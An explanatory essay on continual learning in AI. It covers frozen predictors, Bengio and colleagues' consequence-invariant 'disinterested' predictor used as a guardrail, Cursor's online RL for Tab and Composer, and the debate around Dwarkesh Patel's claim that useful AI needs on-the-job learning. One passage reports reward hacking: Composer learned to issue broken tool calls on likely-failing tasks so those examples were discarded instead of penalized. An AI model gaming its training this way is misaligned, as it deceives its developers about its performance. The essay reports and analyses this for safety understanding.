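# Continual learning, learning from experience, and AI predictors whose safety depends on being frozen

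## Frozen predictors and the ways a model can go on learning

In artificial intelligence, continual learning means that a system makes lasting improvements from experience after its release, without losing abilities it already had. People learn this way all their lives, but developers finish training most AI models before release, and nothing users do afterwards changes the model itself.

Many researchers and company leaders want systems that never stop learning, because such systems could get better at a job with practice and keep up with a changing world. Some safety designs instead rely on systems that stop learning, because if a system only predicts and never learns from the effects of its predictions, its training has not favoured influencing the world over describing it.

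According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. By contrast, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies on its predictor not learning continually. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and no consequence of its published answers may count for or against it in training.

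### Training, freezing, release, replacement

A neural network computes its output from its input using a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this a vast number of times. Large language models, which produce text, go through several stages of such training. The 2026 essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* lists pretraining on huge quantities of data, an intermediate stage called midtraining, supervised fine-tuning (practice on worked examples), and reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward for good output replaces the worked examples.

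Then the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and stops adjusting it. Testers examine that copy, the developer releases it, and some months later a newer model replaces it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post from the company behind the code editor Cursor, Jain (2025) says most language-model providers work this way, training on static datasets or paying people to label data, and putting out a named release every few months. The abstract of a conference talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single, fixed base model.

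Ordinary commercial prediction follows the same cycle on a smaller scale. A guide from Snowflake, a data-software company, demonstrates it with 8,000 invented loan applications spread over 20 weeks. The model in service, the "champion", learns from the first ten weeks, and a "challenger" learns from a window that starts three weeks later. Both then predict the last four weeks, and the challenger replaces the champion if it does significantly better. The approval patterns in the data shift over the weeks. This is concept drift, a change over time in the relation between a predictor's inputs and what it must predict. Neither model learns while in service, so the service stays current only through replacement.

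Because a language model is frozen, it starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, unless the system has some way of keeping notes. Without notes, a researcher who has written one paper with the model's help has to give it that paper again before starting on the follow-up.

### Predictors, agents and a forecast of a bank run

A predictor outputs forecasts or probabilities, while an agent chooses actions to reach a goal. A predictor can deal with the same subjects as an agent, and can be very good at forecasting what agents will do. Bengio and colleagues want one that can model other people's planning and deception, and even forecast the effects of its own published answers, without choosing its answers to bring about those effects. They call such a predictor "disinterested" because its training gives it no stake in which outcomes follow. One use they intend for it is as a guardrail,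 which estimates the harm of a proposed action or answer and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold.

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the chance of the event it is about. Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run by Friday, and the bank's depositors read it. In a run, many depositors withdraw their money at once, often because each expects the others to. A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash, so a run can cause even a bank with sound loans to fail. If the published probability is high, it may frighten depositors into a run, while a low one may calm a panic that was about to start.

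The bank-run system is still a predictor even if its published number strongly affects what people do, as long as nothing selects the number for that effect. The operator can easily break this condition by training the system further on how its published numbers turned out. That training can reward a number that came true through its own influence as much as one that came true because the system judged the situation correctly.

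Labels are a poor guide to which side of the line a product falls on. Cursor's Tab feature, as Jain describes it, predicts a programmer's next action and displays the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. That sounds like a predictor. But its training uses a reward, and in Jain's simplified version an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a displayed suggestion earns on average

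0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds 25 per cent. The model never has to state *p*. It learns a policy for when to display something and what, and its reward depends on what a person does after seeing the output. In the terms used above, Tab is an agent, if a small one.

The same post describes a similar product that works differently. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, fed 11 features into a simple statistical model and showed no suggestion when the score fell below 15 per cent. Jain does not know what the score estimated but guesses that it was the chance the user would accept the suggestion. If so, Copilot had a predictor that produced a probability and a separate, readable rule that acted on it. Bengio and colleagues want roughly the same separation, with a predictor that has no aims and explicit, auditable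 code around it that makes any necessary choices.

### Three levels of continual learning

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways a released system can keep adapting by where the adaptation is stored.

In-context learning happens within one session. Text builds up in the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, so a correction early in a conversation affects later replies. The adaptation is lost when the session ends. Every multi-turn chat product works this way.

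Storage-based learning, which is also widely used, adds a store outside the weights that the system can write to and consult in later sessions. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude models create, edit and delete files in a directory that lasts between conversations. The files sit in the customer's own storage, and the software automatically adds an instruction to check them before doing anything else. Each session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, begins with an empty context, but the user's written instructions and the notes Claude has written from the user's corrections and preferences carry over, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. According to OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, ChatGPT can draw on both past chats and details a user has asked it to keep. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" assembles this memory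 from old conversations, and the company began rolling out a new version in June, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Launches Dreaming V3 Memory System for ChatGPT* (2026).

Parameter-based learning changes the system's parameters after release, usually the weights, in response to what it encounters. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe this level as under research, which seems slightly out of date, because a product in daily use already learns this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that Cursor ships new weights for its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours. Each round collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the new checkpoint before it goes live. The gains in a comparison on real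 users were small. The agent's edits survived in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

Weight-level learning seems to have reached products, although the evidence comes from one company and only from coding. One could object that Composer is only a rapid series of version releases, which Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude from their scope because new releases lack continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. But Composer's five-hour loop learns from users' reactions, so it has most of what they say is missing, even with tests between checkpoints.

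The levels can be combined in any way, and both stored memory and weight changes can apply to one user or to all users. Pacchiardi and colleagues use one notation for all of them. A system has an internal state *z*, which may include its weights, its memories and the conversation so far, and its response to an input *x* is drawn from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). They call a system "frozen" only if its *z* never changes, so a chatbot that takes account of the previous message is not frozen. The term is more commonly used in a looser sense, for a predictor whose weights do not change after release.

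### Four meanings of "frozen"

Someone who calls a system frozen may have any of these in mind:

- The weights do not change.
- The stored memory does not change.
- The training dataset is fixed. Its contents are settled before training begins, and nothing joins them during the run.
- The predictor's own effects never return as a training signal. No outcome that its published predictions may have altered helps to adjust it, or to choose it over a rival.

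A model's weights and the information it draws on can change independently. A model that keeps notes has frozen weights, but its memory changes. Weights can also change while the dataset stays fixed. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the data and the starting assumptions together determine the probabilities that the predictor should give, and further computation brings it closer to them without any new data. A developer could keep training such a predictor on the same data for months after release, changing its weights without teaching it anything about the effects of its forecasts.

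The reverse combination is more worrying. Suppose the bank-run service has two forecasters with frozen weights, publishes their forecasts in alternate weeks, and after a year keeps the one whose forecasts came true more often. No weights have changed, but the choice may have favoured a forecaster because it influenced depositors. Snowflake's contest between champion and challenger avoids this problem only because its loan applicants are invented and never saw a score. Bengio and colleagues explicitly forbid choosing among checkpoints by their errors after deployment, because they count it as feedback, just like training on those errors.

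The safety argument for frozen predictors depends on consequence-invariance, the formal requirement that training never favour a predictor because of what its released predictions bring about. The other kinds of freezing help but are less central to the argument. If the dataset is fixed, a predictor would gain nothing in the current training run by influencing what data is collected later. Keeping no state between queries makes it harder for a predictor to sustain a plan across many of them.

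Composer shows what a returning signal can do. Its training pipeline at first threw away examples in which the model had issued an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Nobody had asked for this behaviour, but training had moved the weights towards whatever earned reward in the whole setup, including its faults. The team fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

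### Search, notes and a new model every three months

Three common ways of keeping a model up to date make the differences concrete.

| | Weights | Stored memory | Training dataset | Own effects as a training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with web search | Fixed | The model writes nothing, but the web changes | Fixed | Absent, though effects return as evidence |
| Model with a notes file | Fixed | Changes | Fixed | Absent, unless results decide which notes survive |
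| Model replaced every three months, trained on newer text | Fixed between replacements | None needed | Grows at each replacement | Depends on how the new run uses the old forecasts |

If the bank-run forecaster has a search engine, the effects of one forecast can change the next. Suppose it publishes a high estimate of the risk of a run on Monday. On Tuesday depositors queue outside the branches, and newspapers report that the forecast alarmed them. On Wednesday the forecaster retrieves those reports and publishes a higher estimate. This feedback loop could spiral, but it runs through the forecaster's input, and no training step has rewarded Monday's estimate for its effects. The forecaster is therefore still consequence-invariant, but depositors may still lose their bank, because consequence-invariance does not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues handle those separately.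 Their predictor estimates what would follow if a given answer were published, and where several answers would each prove true once published, the surrounding code chooses among them by stated criteria.

Whether search violates the freeze on memory depends on what counts as part of the system. Pacchiardi and colleagues class retrieval from a document store as storage-based learning, but they group a store whose index changes over time partly with changes to the parameters. Part of the system is changing if the operator maintains the index, whereas only the model's surroundings have changed if it searches the open web. A depositor reading the forecast could not tell which of these had happened.

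A notes file raises a subtler problem because its effect depends on what it contains. "The chief executive resigned on Tuesday" is news. "Withdrawals followed the high figures in March" records the forecaster's own effects, though it may be useful. "High figures tend to come true, so lean high" is a strategy, and it would shape later forecasts as surely as a change to the weights, without any training run. If the operator also kept the notes that went with good scores and deleted the rest, the file would in effect become a way to train the forecaster. The design of Bengio and colleagues avoids this problem because its predictor keeps no state between queries and so cannot have a notes file.

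Notes that one model stores can also be used to train its successor's weights. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* says that the company may use users' content, including memories, to improve its models unless they turn this off, and that Team and Enterprise customers are exempt.

The last option, replacement, looks the safest of the three but is the hardest to judge. Each model has frozen weights from release to retirement, and each training run has a fixed dataset. But three months of newer text will include the old model's forecasts, the press coverage of them, and what happened to the banks. Bengio and colleagues allow outcomes observed after deployment to enter an enlarged dataset for a later run, as ordinary observations marked with their context. In the same paper, they forbid letting deployment outcomes influence the selection of future predictors. The two rules are compatible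 if the operator treats old forecasts and their aftermath as events for the new model to explain, and never favors a candidate because published numbers like its own came true. It is much less clear whether an operator could keep to that through a dozen replacements, especially if they check each new model against the old one's live record.

How often a model is retrained does not help decide whether it counts as frozen. Composer's weights are also fixed between replacements, for about five hours at a time. Composer differs from a forecaster retrained each quarter on a documented past because each new version is trained with rewards based on how users reacted to the previous one.

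## The claim that useful AI needs continual learning

The best-known argument against frozen models is about jobs, and it grew out of Dwarkesh Patel's attempts to use language models to help produce his podcast. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting, and write essays with him passage by passage. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) rated them five out of ten at these tasks and said he still paid a person to do the transcripts. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any mental work a person can.) He estimated that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

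In 2026 he extended the argument, saying that workers become valuable through months of feedback, while a model loses what it learns in a session when the session ends. A longer context cannot make up for this, he argues, because lasting skill has to be stored in the weights. Developers cannot teach everything beforehand, because many skills involve situations that cannot be repeated thousands of times for practice, and the most useful information becomes available only once the model is at work. He concludes that a model that cannot learn from its work cannot do a whole job. The steps in this argument vary a good deal in strength, and his critics mostly dispute different steps.

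### What six months in a job teaches

Patel thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements as they practise, and less because of raw intelligence. His editors became very good by noticing what his audience liked. He adds in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that employers often get no net benefit from a new hire for six months or more.

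In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts this point and uses it to argue against Patel. Some employees cost more than they bring in for years. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and about four more of residency, which others have to subsidise. Hardly anyone invests that much in fitting an AI system to one job, and Mowshowitz thinks this is sensible while models improve so quickly. If progress stopped, the investment would start to pay off. This is a good objection to Patel's estimate of a quarter, which assumes that progress stops but also seems to assume that customers would keep using the models much as they do now.

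Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, rejects the comparison with employees. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argues that AI developers no longer need to copy human intelligence, much as aircraft makers stopped copying birds. He expects language-model systems to learn continually, but not the way people do, and thinks they may be more valuable for helping workers than for replacing them.

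Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that learning on the job matters but doubted that it was the first obstacle. In his reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay, he pointed out that AI systems working alone on software could not match people given three hours. The systems usually failed because they were confused or bad at acting independently, and a few months with the firm would not have fixed that. For Patel's podcast tasks, he guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would be enough.

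### Notes, long contexts and the saxophone

Models do adapt within a session. When Patel writes an essay with one, its early suggestions are bad, but they improve after he rewrites a paragraph to show it what he wanted. The model loses this by the next session, and a summary preserves only some of it. Claude Code can summarise a long conversation to compress it, but Patel found that it would then often undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

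Mowshowitz thinks a user could fix most of this. Patel could start each session with examples of his edits, and a programmer could explain an optimisation in a code comment, where the model would see it before changing anything. Mowshowitz was not sure in 2025 that the comment would work. Memory products have since started doing something similar, so AIs no longer lose everything when a session ends. Patel now claims only that AIs cannot do *whole jobs* as well as people if text notes are all they can carry from one session to the next (Dwarkesh Podcast, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, August 2026).

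Patel's main support is an analogy. A student who has never touched a saxophone tries to play one, writes down what went wrong and leaves. The next student, also a beginner, reads the notes and tries. Patel says nobody will play well at the first attempt, however many students take a turn, because the skill has to build up in a brain. Mowshowitz answers that an AI's notes can run to millions of tokens and that an operator can restart the same AI from the same state any number of times. He is also confident that he could, with enough work, write a program for a robot that plays the saxophone, though he grants that a language model could not do this without other tools. Using a robot changes the task, but an employer who wants results does not care where the skill is stored. The saxophone is also unusually hard to teach in words. Patel wrote in 2025 that summaries would be brittle "in domains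 outside of software engineering", so they may still work in jobs that consist mostly of text.

A better reply, which Patel sets out himself, is to keep the entire record in the model's context window instead of relying on notes. A job that involves reading and writing 30,000 tokens a day would produce 3.75 million tokens in six months, or about 125 working days. According to Transformer, several companies offered context windows of one to two million tokens at the start of 2026, so the record of a text-only job would have been less than four times the size of those windows. Video takes far more tokens, about a million per hour by Patel's estimate.

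He objects that this storage is wasteful. Llama 3 70B keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, known as the KV cache, for every token of context. Its 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, which is only 0.075 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens, about 35 million times less. At 320 kilobytes per token, the cache becomes larger than the weights after roughly 440,000 tokens, and the six-month record would take 1.2 terabytes. He argues that people compress experience into intuitions and do not keep all of it at hand. But he also lists working methods for shrinking the cache and does not think architecture is the basic bottleneck, so the storage requirement looks more like an engineering problem than a reason why context could never be enough.

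Whether models can use a very long context well is less clear. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that quality may fall when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks carry over poorly to long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into it. Amodei's remark could equally be a reason to train on longer contexts. Amodei is optimistic about continual learning in general. Transformer quotes him as saying in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that it was "not as difficult as it seems", but the quotation does not include the evidence.

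*Prosaic Continual Learning* defends the most general form of this reply, that context and memory together can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It also sketches an untested proposal for using reinforcement learning to make models better at this.

### Can fixed weights take in a new subject?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a more theoretical argument for Patel's side in March 2026. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten summarized it as the claim that nobody can get a continual learner from an imitation learner.

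Pretraining teaches a network to imitate text by people whose brains changed as they wrote and learned. Once training ends, the network's weights stay fixed. To imitate someone who is learning, it would have to match the result of millions of small changes to a brain using only its activations, the temporary values it computes from the text in its context window. Byrnes thinks this is hopeless when the person is learning anything deep.

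Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that the books do not answer, or take the theory further. A reader has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. The network produces each token in one forward pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers before it. If the subject takes more successive steps than the network has layers, one pass cannot complete them all. He thinks writing out its reasoning would not help, because the model would read that reasoning with the same weights it had when it failed to understand the textbooks. A human student's brain, by contrast, changes as the student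 reads.

Critics dispute the point about layers, arguing that each token the network writes carries a result from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next, so a long chain of reasoning can contain as many successive steps as necessary. A model might write an explanation of matrices that suits its own early layers. The cache would then hold a rich representation that later passes could use, and would play the role that changed connections play in a brain. Byrnes answers that the textbooks already contain explanations, and that the model's own would only add more of the same. His critics think reinforcement learning could teach a model which explanations work for it and when to look for a better one. They concede that current models are bad at this and that such training would be inefficient.

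Nobody has run the experiment, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and models do worse in idiosyncratic private code than in familiar code. Both facts fit Byrnes's view. But Planned Obsolescence (2026) describes a flurry of news about AI proving dozens of esoteric theorems, which shows how far models can go with concepts they already have. This would not surprise Byrnes, because his doubt is about whether models can build up a large new set of concepts without changing their weights.

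Even if he is right, his conclusion is narrower than Patel's. He leaves open that a developer could collect a model's experience and run further training on it in a loop, and the learning would then come from the loop rather than from imitation. Also, few jobs require a new employee to master something like linear algebra from scratch. Much of what people learn in six months is more like which supplier delivers late, which a notes file can hold.

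### Skills that nobody can rehearse a thousand times

If a model cannot learn on the job, its developer might teach it the job beforehand. According to Patel, the leading labs are betting on this. They train models on very large numbers of tasks whose results software can check, and hope the models develop a general ability to plan, recover from mistakes and learn within a session.

His doubts start from computer use, in which a model operates ordinary programs and websites. The results are easy to check, since an order, for example, either went through or did not, but he sees much slower progress there than in coding. He attributes this partly to models getting less data of this kind and to video filling the context quickly, but more to the difficulty of repeating the same task many times. An AI developer can give a thousand copies of a model identical copies of a software project and have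 them all try to add the same feature. It cannot send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them.

Developers can build imitations of Gmail or Slack for AI systems to practise on. Patel expects AI systems to get good enough at coding to build these themselves, after which their computer use should improve a lot. But nobody can build a faithful copy of a lawsuit, an election or a new company. The outcome takes months or years, and nobody can replay events with one decision changed to see whether it mattered.

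Repetition matters because training uses data so inefficiently. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person who takes in 2,000 words an hour encounters about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, whereas leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, though the ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 at 100 trillion. The inefficiency persists after pretraining, when a common method of reinforcement learning has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student may do a textbook problem once or twice.

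Larger models need less data, so one might hope that size alone will close the gap. Patel uses a published formula, the Chinchilla scaling law, to show why it will not. The formula gives a model's error *L* in predicting text from its number of weights *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

*E*, *A* and *B* are constants. When a developer divides its computing budget optimally between size and data, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1.82 without making the model any worse, so the developer could cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, which is very small compared with a gap of many thousands.

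A reader commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that people would do terribly at predicting the next token, so error on that task is a poor basis for comparing them with models. The reader also thinks models need less data than people to learn a new language from text in their context. This weakens the comparison for learning in context but not for training, which Patel says must change.

Greenblatt agrees that there is a gap but thinks it is one of degree. He suggests that people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and then adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning that makes very good use of each example. AI systems are worse than people at reliably judging their own work and at learning much from one case, but they are improving at both. He expects them to automate AI research before they match the best human learners. He also estimates the computation in a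 human lifetime at about 3 × 10^23 operations, while training runs were heading for 10^27, over 3,000 times as many. If a model matched human learning using a similar amount of computation, it would become vastly superhuman almost at once.

EfficientZero, a system Patel describes, is a partial precedent for learning from less real practice. It would probably beat a human beginner at an unfamiliar Atari game if each had two hours of play, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. Patel speculates that future models could rehearse in simulations of their own workplaces, but he admits that the world is much harder to simulate than a game.

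Patel acknowledges that it is an open empirical question whether practice on repeatable tasks carries over to unrepeatable ones. His point about simulators shows where training will be slow and expensive, but not that a model trained on enough other things would run a lawsuit badly.

### What only deployment reveals

Patel estimates that a leading lab uses 30 to 50 per cent of its computing to serve users, and that almost none of that work improves the model. He thinks this wastes the best information available: what organisations use the model for, how they work internally, and what mistakes the model makes there.

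Some products already train a model's weights on data from deployment, but this kind of learning does not yet do what Patel wants continual learning for. Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and all of them provide data about the same thing, which edits people accept. The knowledge Patel most wants a model to acquire, such as how one company's departments fit together, belongs to a single deployment and cannot go into training shared by everyone. One person's session is also far too little data to train weights on with current methods. Patel recognizes this problem and concludes that continual learning and learning from little data are closely connected.

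A developer could also collect several months of permitted user sessions and train the next release on them, keeping each model frozen while people use it. Patel's answer in August was commercial. Anthropic had used its model Mythos internally since February but did not release it to the public until June, and with continual learning such a delay would give up four months of experience to a competitor. That may be a strong incentive, but it doesn't show that periodic replacement would fail to produce a useful model. The gains from very wide deployment may also be smaller than the argument implies. A passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site predicts that each of the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal and the next thousand would learn less.

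### Who agrees, and with what

Supporters of the claim often cite Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, another early member of OpenAI, but each agrees with a slightly different claim. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever said that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". His remark concerns how well a system applies what it has learned. It supports Patel's view that training is wasteful more directly than his view that models need to learn after release, since a frozen model that generalised well might manage many unfamiliar jobs.

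In his October 2025 interview, *AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy called the remaining problems tractable but difficult. According to Transformer, he thinks the field is "three or four or five" major papers from solving continual learning. He gives less weight to the human example than Patel does. In Mowshowitz's summary (thezvi, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*), Karpathy agreed that evolution had packed learning algorithms into DNA, but added that the field is trying to build useful things, not animals.

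Lambert returned to the dispute in 2026, in a comment under Patel's essay on data. He compared the interest in continual learning to the bad career strategy of working on your weaknesses instead of making the most of your strengths, and warned that human-like learning might take $100 trillion of research. Patel replied that it makes a lot of sense for labs to keep scaling what works, and that he was asking what still separates current systems from AGI. The two no longer disagree much about whether models can be useful without continual learning.

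### Longer tasks and more revenue, with fixed weights

The last two years are a rough test of this claim, because models improved a great deal even though each one's weights stayed fixed after release. Transformer describes deployed frontier models as frozen, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also finds no frontier model that learns through its weights. Cursor's Composer is an exception among products, but most of the reported progress came from general-purpose models that improved from one release to the next.

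METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026 a preview of Claude Mythos had reached at least 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its current tasks unreliable. A mid-January forecast at Planned Obsolescence of the software time horizon for all of 2026 looked too low by early March. Without continual learning, models therefore exceeded the three-hour limit that Greenblatt described in 2025, as he had suggested they might overcome other obstacles.

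However, a time horizon cannot test Patel's main claim. It measures how well a model does separate tasks, and a model with a 16-hour horizon might do its fiftieth task for the same employer no better than its first. To test the claim, someone would have to follow a system through months of related work and see whether it improved the way a new employee does.

Rising AI revenue has weakened the broadest version of Patel's argument. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he took the labs' low revenue as a sign that models were nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers, and said it was four orders of magnitude too small. That figure is hard to believe, because Sherwood News (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* that OpenAI alone had annualised revenue of over 20 billion dollars, and ten thousand times that is more than the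 output of the world economy. By June 2026, Patel read the revenue curves as evidence that training models on common tasks creates enormous value, even without human-like learning. In August, Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed 65 billion dollars by the end of July.

Evidence from firms that use AI is less one-sided. McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40 per cent of companies with over a billion dollars in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year before, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The figures don't show whether this is because agents can do many tasks but few whole jobs, or because large companies are slow to reorganise, an explanation that Patel dismisses as an excuse for missing capabilities.

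### The forecast for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest prediction against Patel. Transformer quotes him as forecasting that in 2026 continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way". With less than three months of the year left, this looks unlikely. Patel was still writing in August about what would change "once we have continual learning", and no general-purpose model is known to learn from each user's work by updating its weights. "Satisfying" is vague enough to argue over, and Douglas could point to Composer's frequent updates or to better memory products, but neither gives an employer a system that learns one company's work as a new hire would.

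Other forecasts are later. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds by the end of 2028, because he expected AI systems to speed up AI research once they could outperform the best human programmers. In the scenario, developers reach continual learning in crude steps, fine-tuning every week and eventually every day on more and more data from real work.

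Patel now describes something similar for the end of 2027. A model works beside its user for a week, the user gives a thumbs up or down, and if the user approves, the week's experience is trained into the model's weights. He does not say whether this replaces his bet on 2032, which set a higher standard, but he evidently expects a first version much sooner than he used to.

### Useful, able to replace a worker, general

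The argument fails as a claim about usefulness. Customers pay tens of billions of dollars a year for models whose weights don't change after release, and Patel accepts that these models are valuable. His reasoning also has little direct bearing on a system that only predicts. The bank-run forecaster, like a guardrail, answers limited questions and doesn't have to learn a job over six months. It may go out of date, but that is a separate problem.

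The claim is stronger for replacing workers, though not for every job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel wrote that nobody could automate even a single job by building in a fixed set of skills. By June 2026 he was describing bank tellers and travel agents as examples of work predictable enough for earlier technology to automate. The remaining claim is about jobs that depend on unwritten knowledge of one organisation, and in which results come slowly and nobody can repeat the circumstances. A system quite likely needs some lasting way to learn after release to do those jobs. The evidence does not show that the learning has to be in the weights. Notes and long contexts might be enough, particularly where the work is mostly text. A frozen model that kept improving over six months in such a job would refute Patel's version.

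Whether a general system needs continual learning depends largely on how "general" is defined. Lambert thinks existing models already count as AGI. Patel requires a system that could completely automate 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, so by his definition it needs continual learning if more than 5 per cent of those jobs require it. If a general system is one that can study an unfamiliar subject until it can add to it, Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would be a better test than any measure of revenue or task length.

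## The call for agents that learn from streams of experience

Patel's argument is about jobs, but David Silver and Richard Sutton have made a much broader case for systems that never stop learning. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. Silver, his former student, was central to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind programs that mastered Go and chess. Silver and Sutton predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025) that agents will come to learn mostly from their own interactions with the world, and that this data will eventually far exceed the human data used in today's systems.

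They make two complaints about human data. The first is that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the sources that could improve a strong system, or soon will. They also say that progress from imitating human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they give no measurements. Their second complaint is that even with an endless supply of human data, a system that imitates people can become competent at what people do, but it won't find in that data a theorem that nobody has proved.

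Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that software can check. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then produced a hundred million more by working with the proving software, and became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that practice can take a system beyond its human examples, but weaker evidence for learning after release, because a developer can do all of this practice before release and then freeze the system.

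Despite its reputation, the chapter also doesn't require an agent to learn by updating its weights. A footnote allows the agent to adapt "by any means", including within its context window. Sutton has since been stricter. In Sequoia Capital's interview with him and his former student Khurram Javed, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the host mentioned that chatbots keep memories and learn in context, and Sutton answered that their weights never change.

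Developers who run short of human text can generate synthetic data, but Silver and Sutton think any fixed procedure for generating it will fall behind as the agent improves. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton called synthetic data a big mistake. He and Javed rely on the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent. An agent therefore has to use rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Javed added that generating useful data takes human expertise. To train a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat, engineers would first have to work out what data it needs, whereas the drone could learn by flying.

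The host objected that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied by asking how many engineers it had taken to build those simulators and keep correcting them. That is a fair point about labor, but AlphaProof doesn't fit his argument well. Its hundred million proofs came from a small artificial world that people had built, and software checked whether each proof was valid. Where software can check the answers, human expertise is less of a bottleneck than Javed suggests.

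### A health assistant with months of experience

Silver and Sutton propose four changes to current systems, and their recurring example of a health assistant shows how the changes fit together.

The assistant would have a *stream of experience*, one long, unbroken sequence of observations, actions and rewards. It would follow a user's sleep, activity and diet through a wearable device for many months, and change its advice as it learned what worked. A long stream would also let it pursue long-term goals. A hard week of exercise may leave someone worse off on Friday but fitter in June, so training that scored only Friday's conversation would penalize recommending it. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the University of Alberta, where Sutton has long taught, goes further, arguing that if the world is too big for an agent ever to find the best policy,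 learning means adapting for ever.

The agent's *actions and observations* would involve direct interaction with the world as well as conversation. Silver and Sutton cite agents that already operate a computer through the same screen and controls a person uses, and imagine others that monitor environmental sensors, point a telescope or run a robotic arm in a laboratory.

Its *rewards* would be grounded, meaning they would come from measured effects in the world. In the usual method, an expert judges the assistant's advice before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and think it limits the agent's performance because the agent cannot discover a strategy that the expert underrates. A grounded reward would instead use the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. People can still supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted,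 rather than judging the recipe by reading it. By this test, Cursor's Tab learns largely from prejudgement, since a programmer usually accepts a suggestion before running it. A reward for edits that survived in the code would be better grounded.

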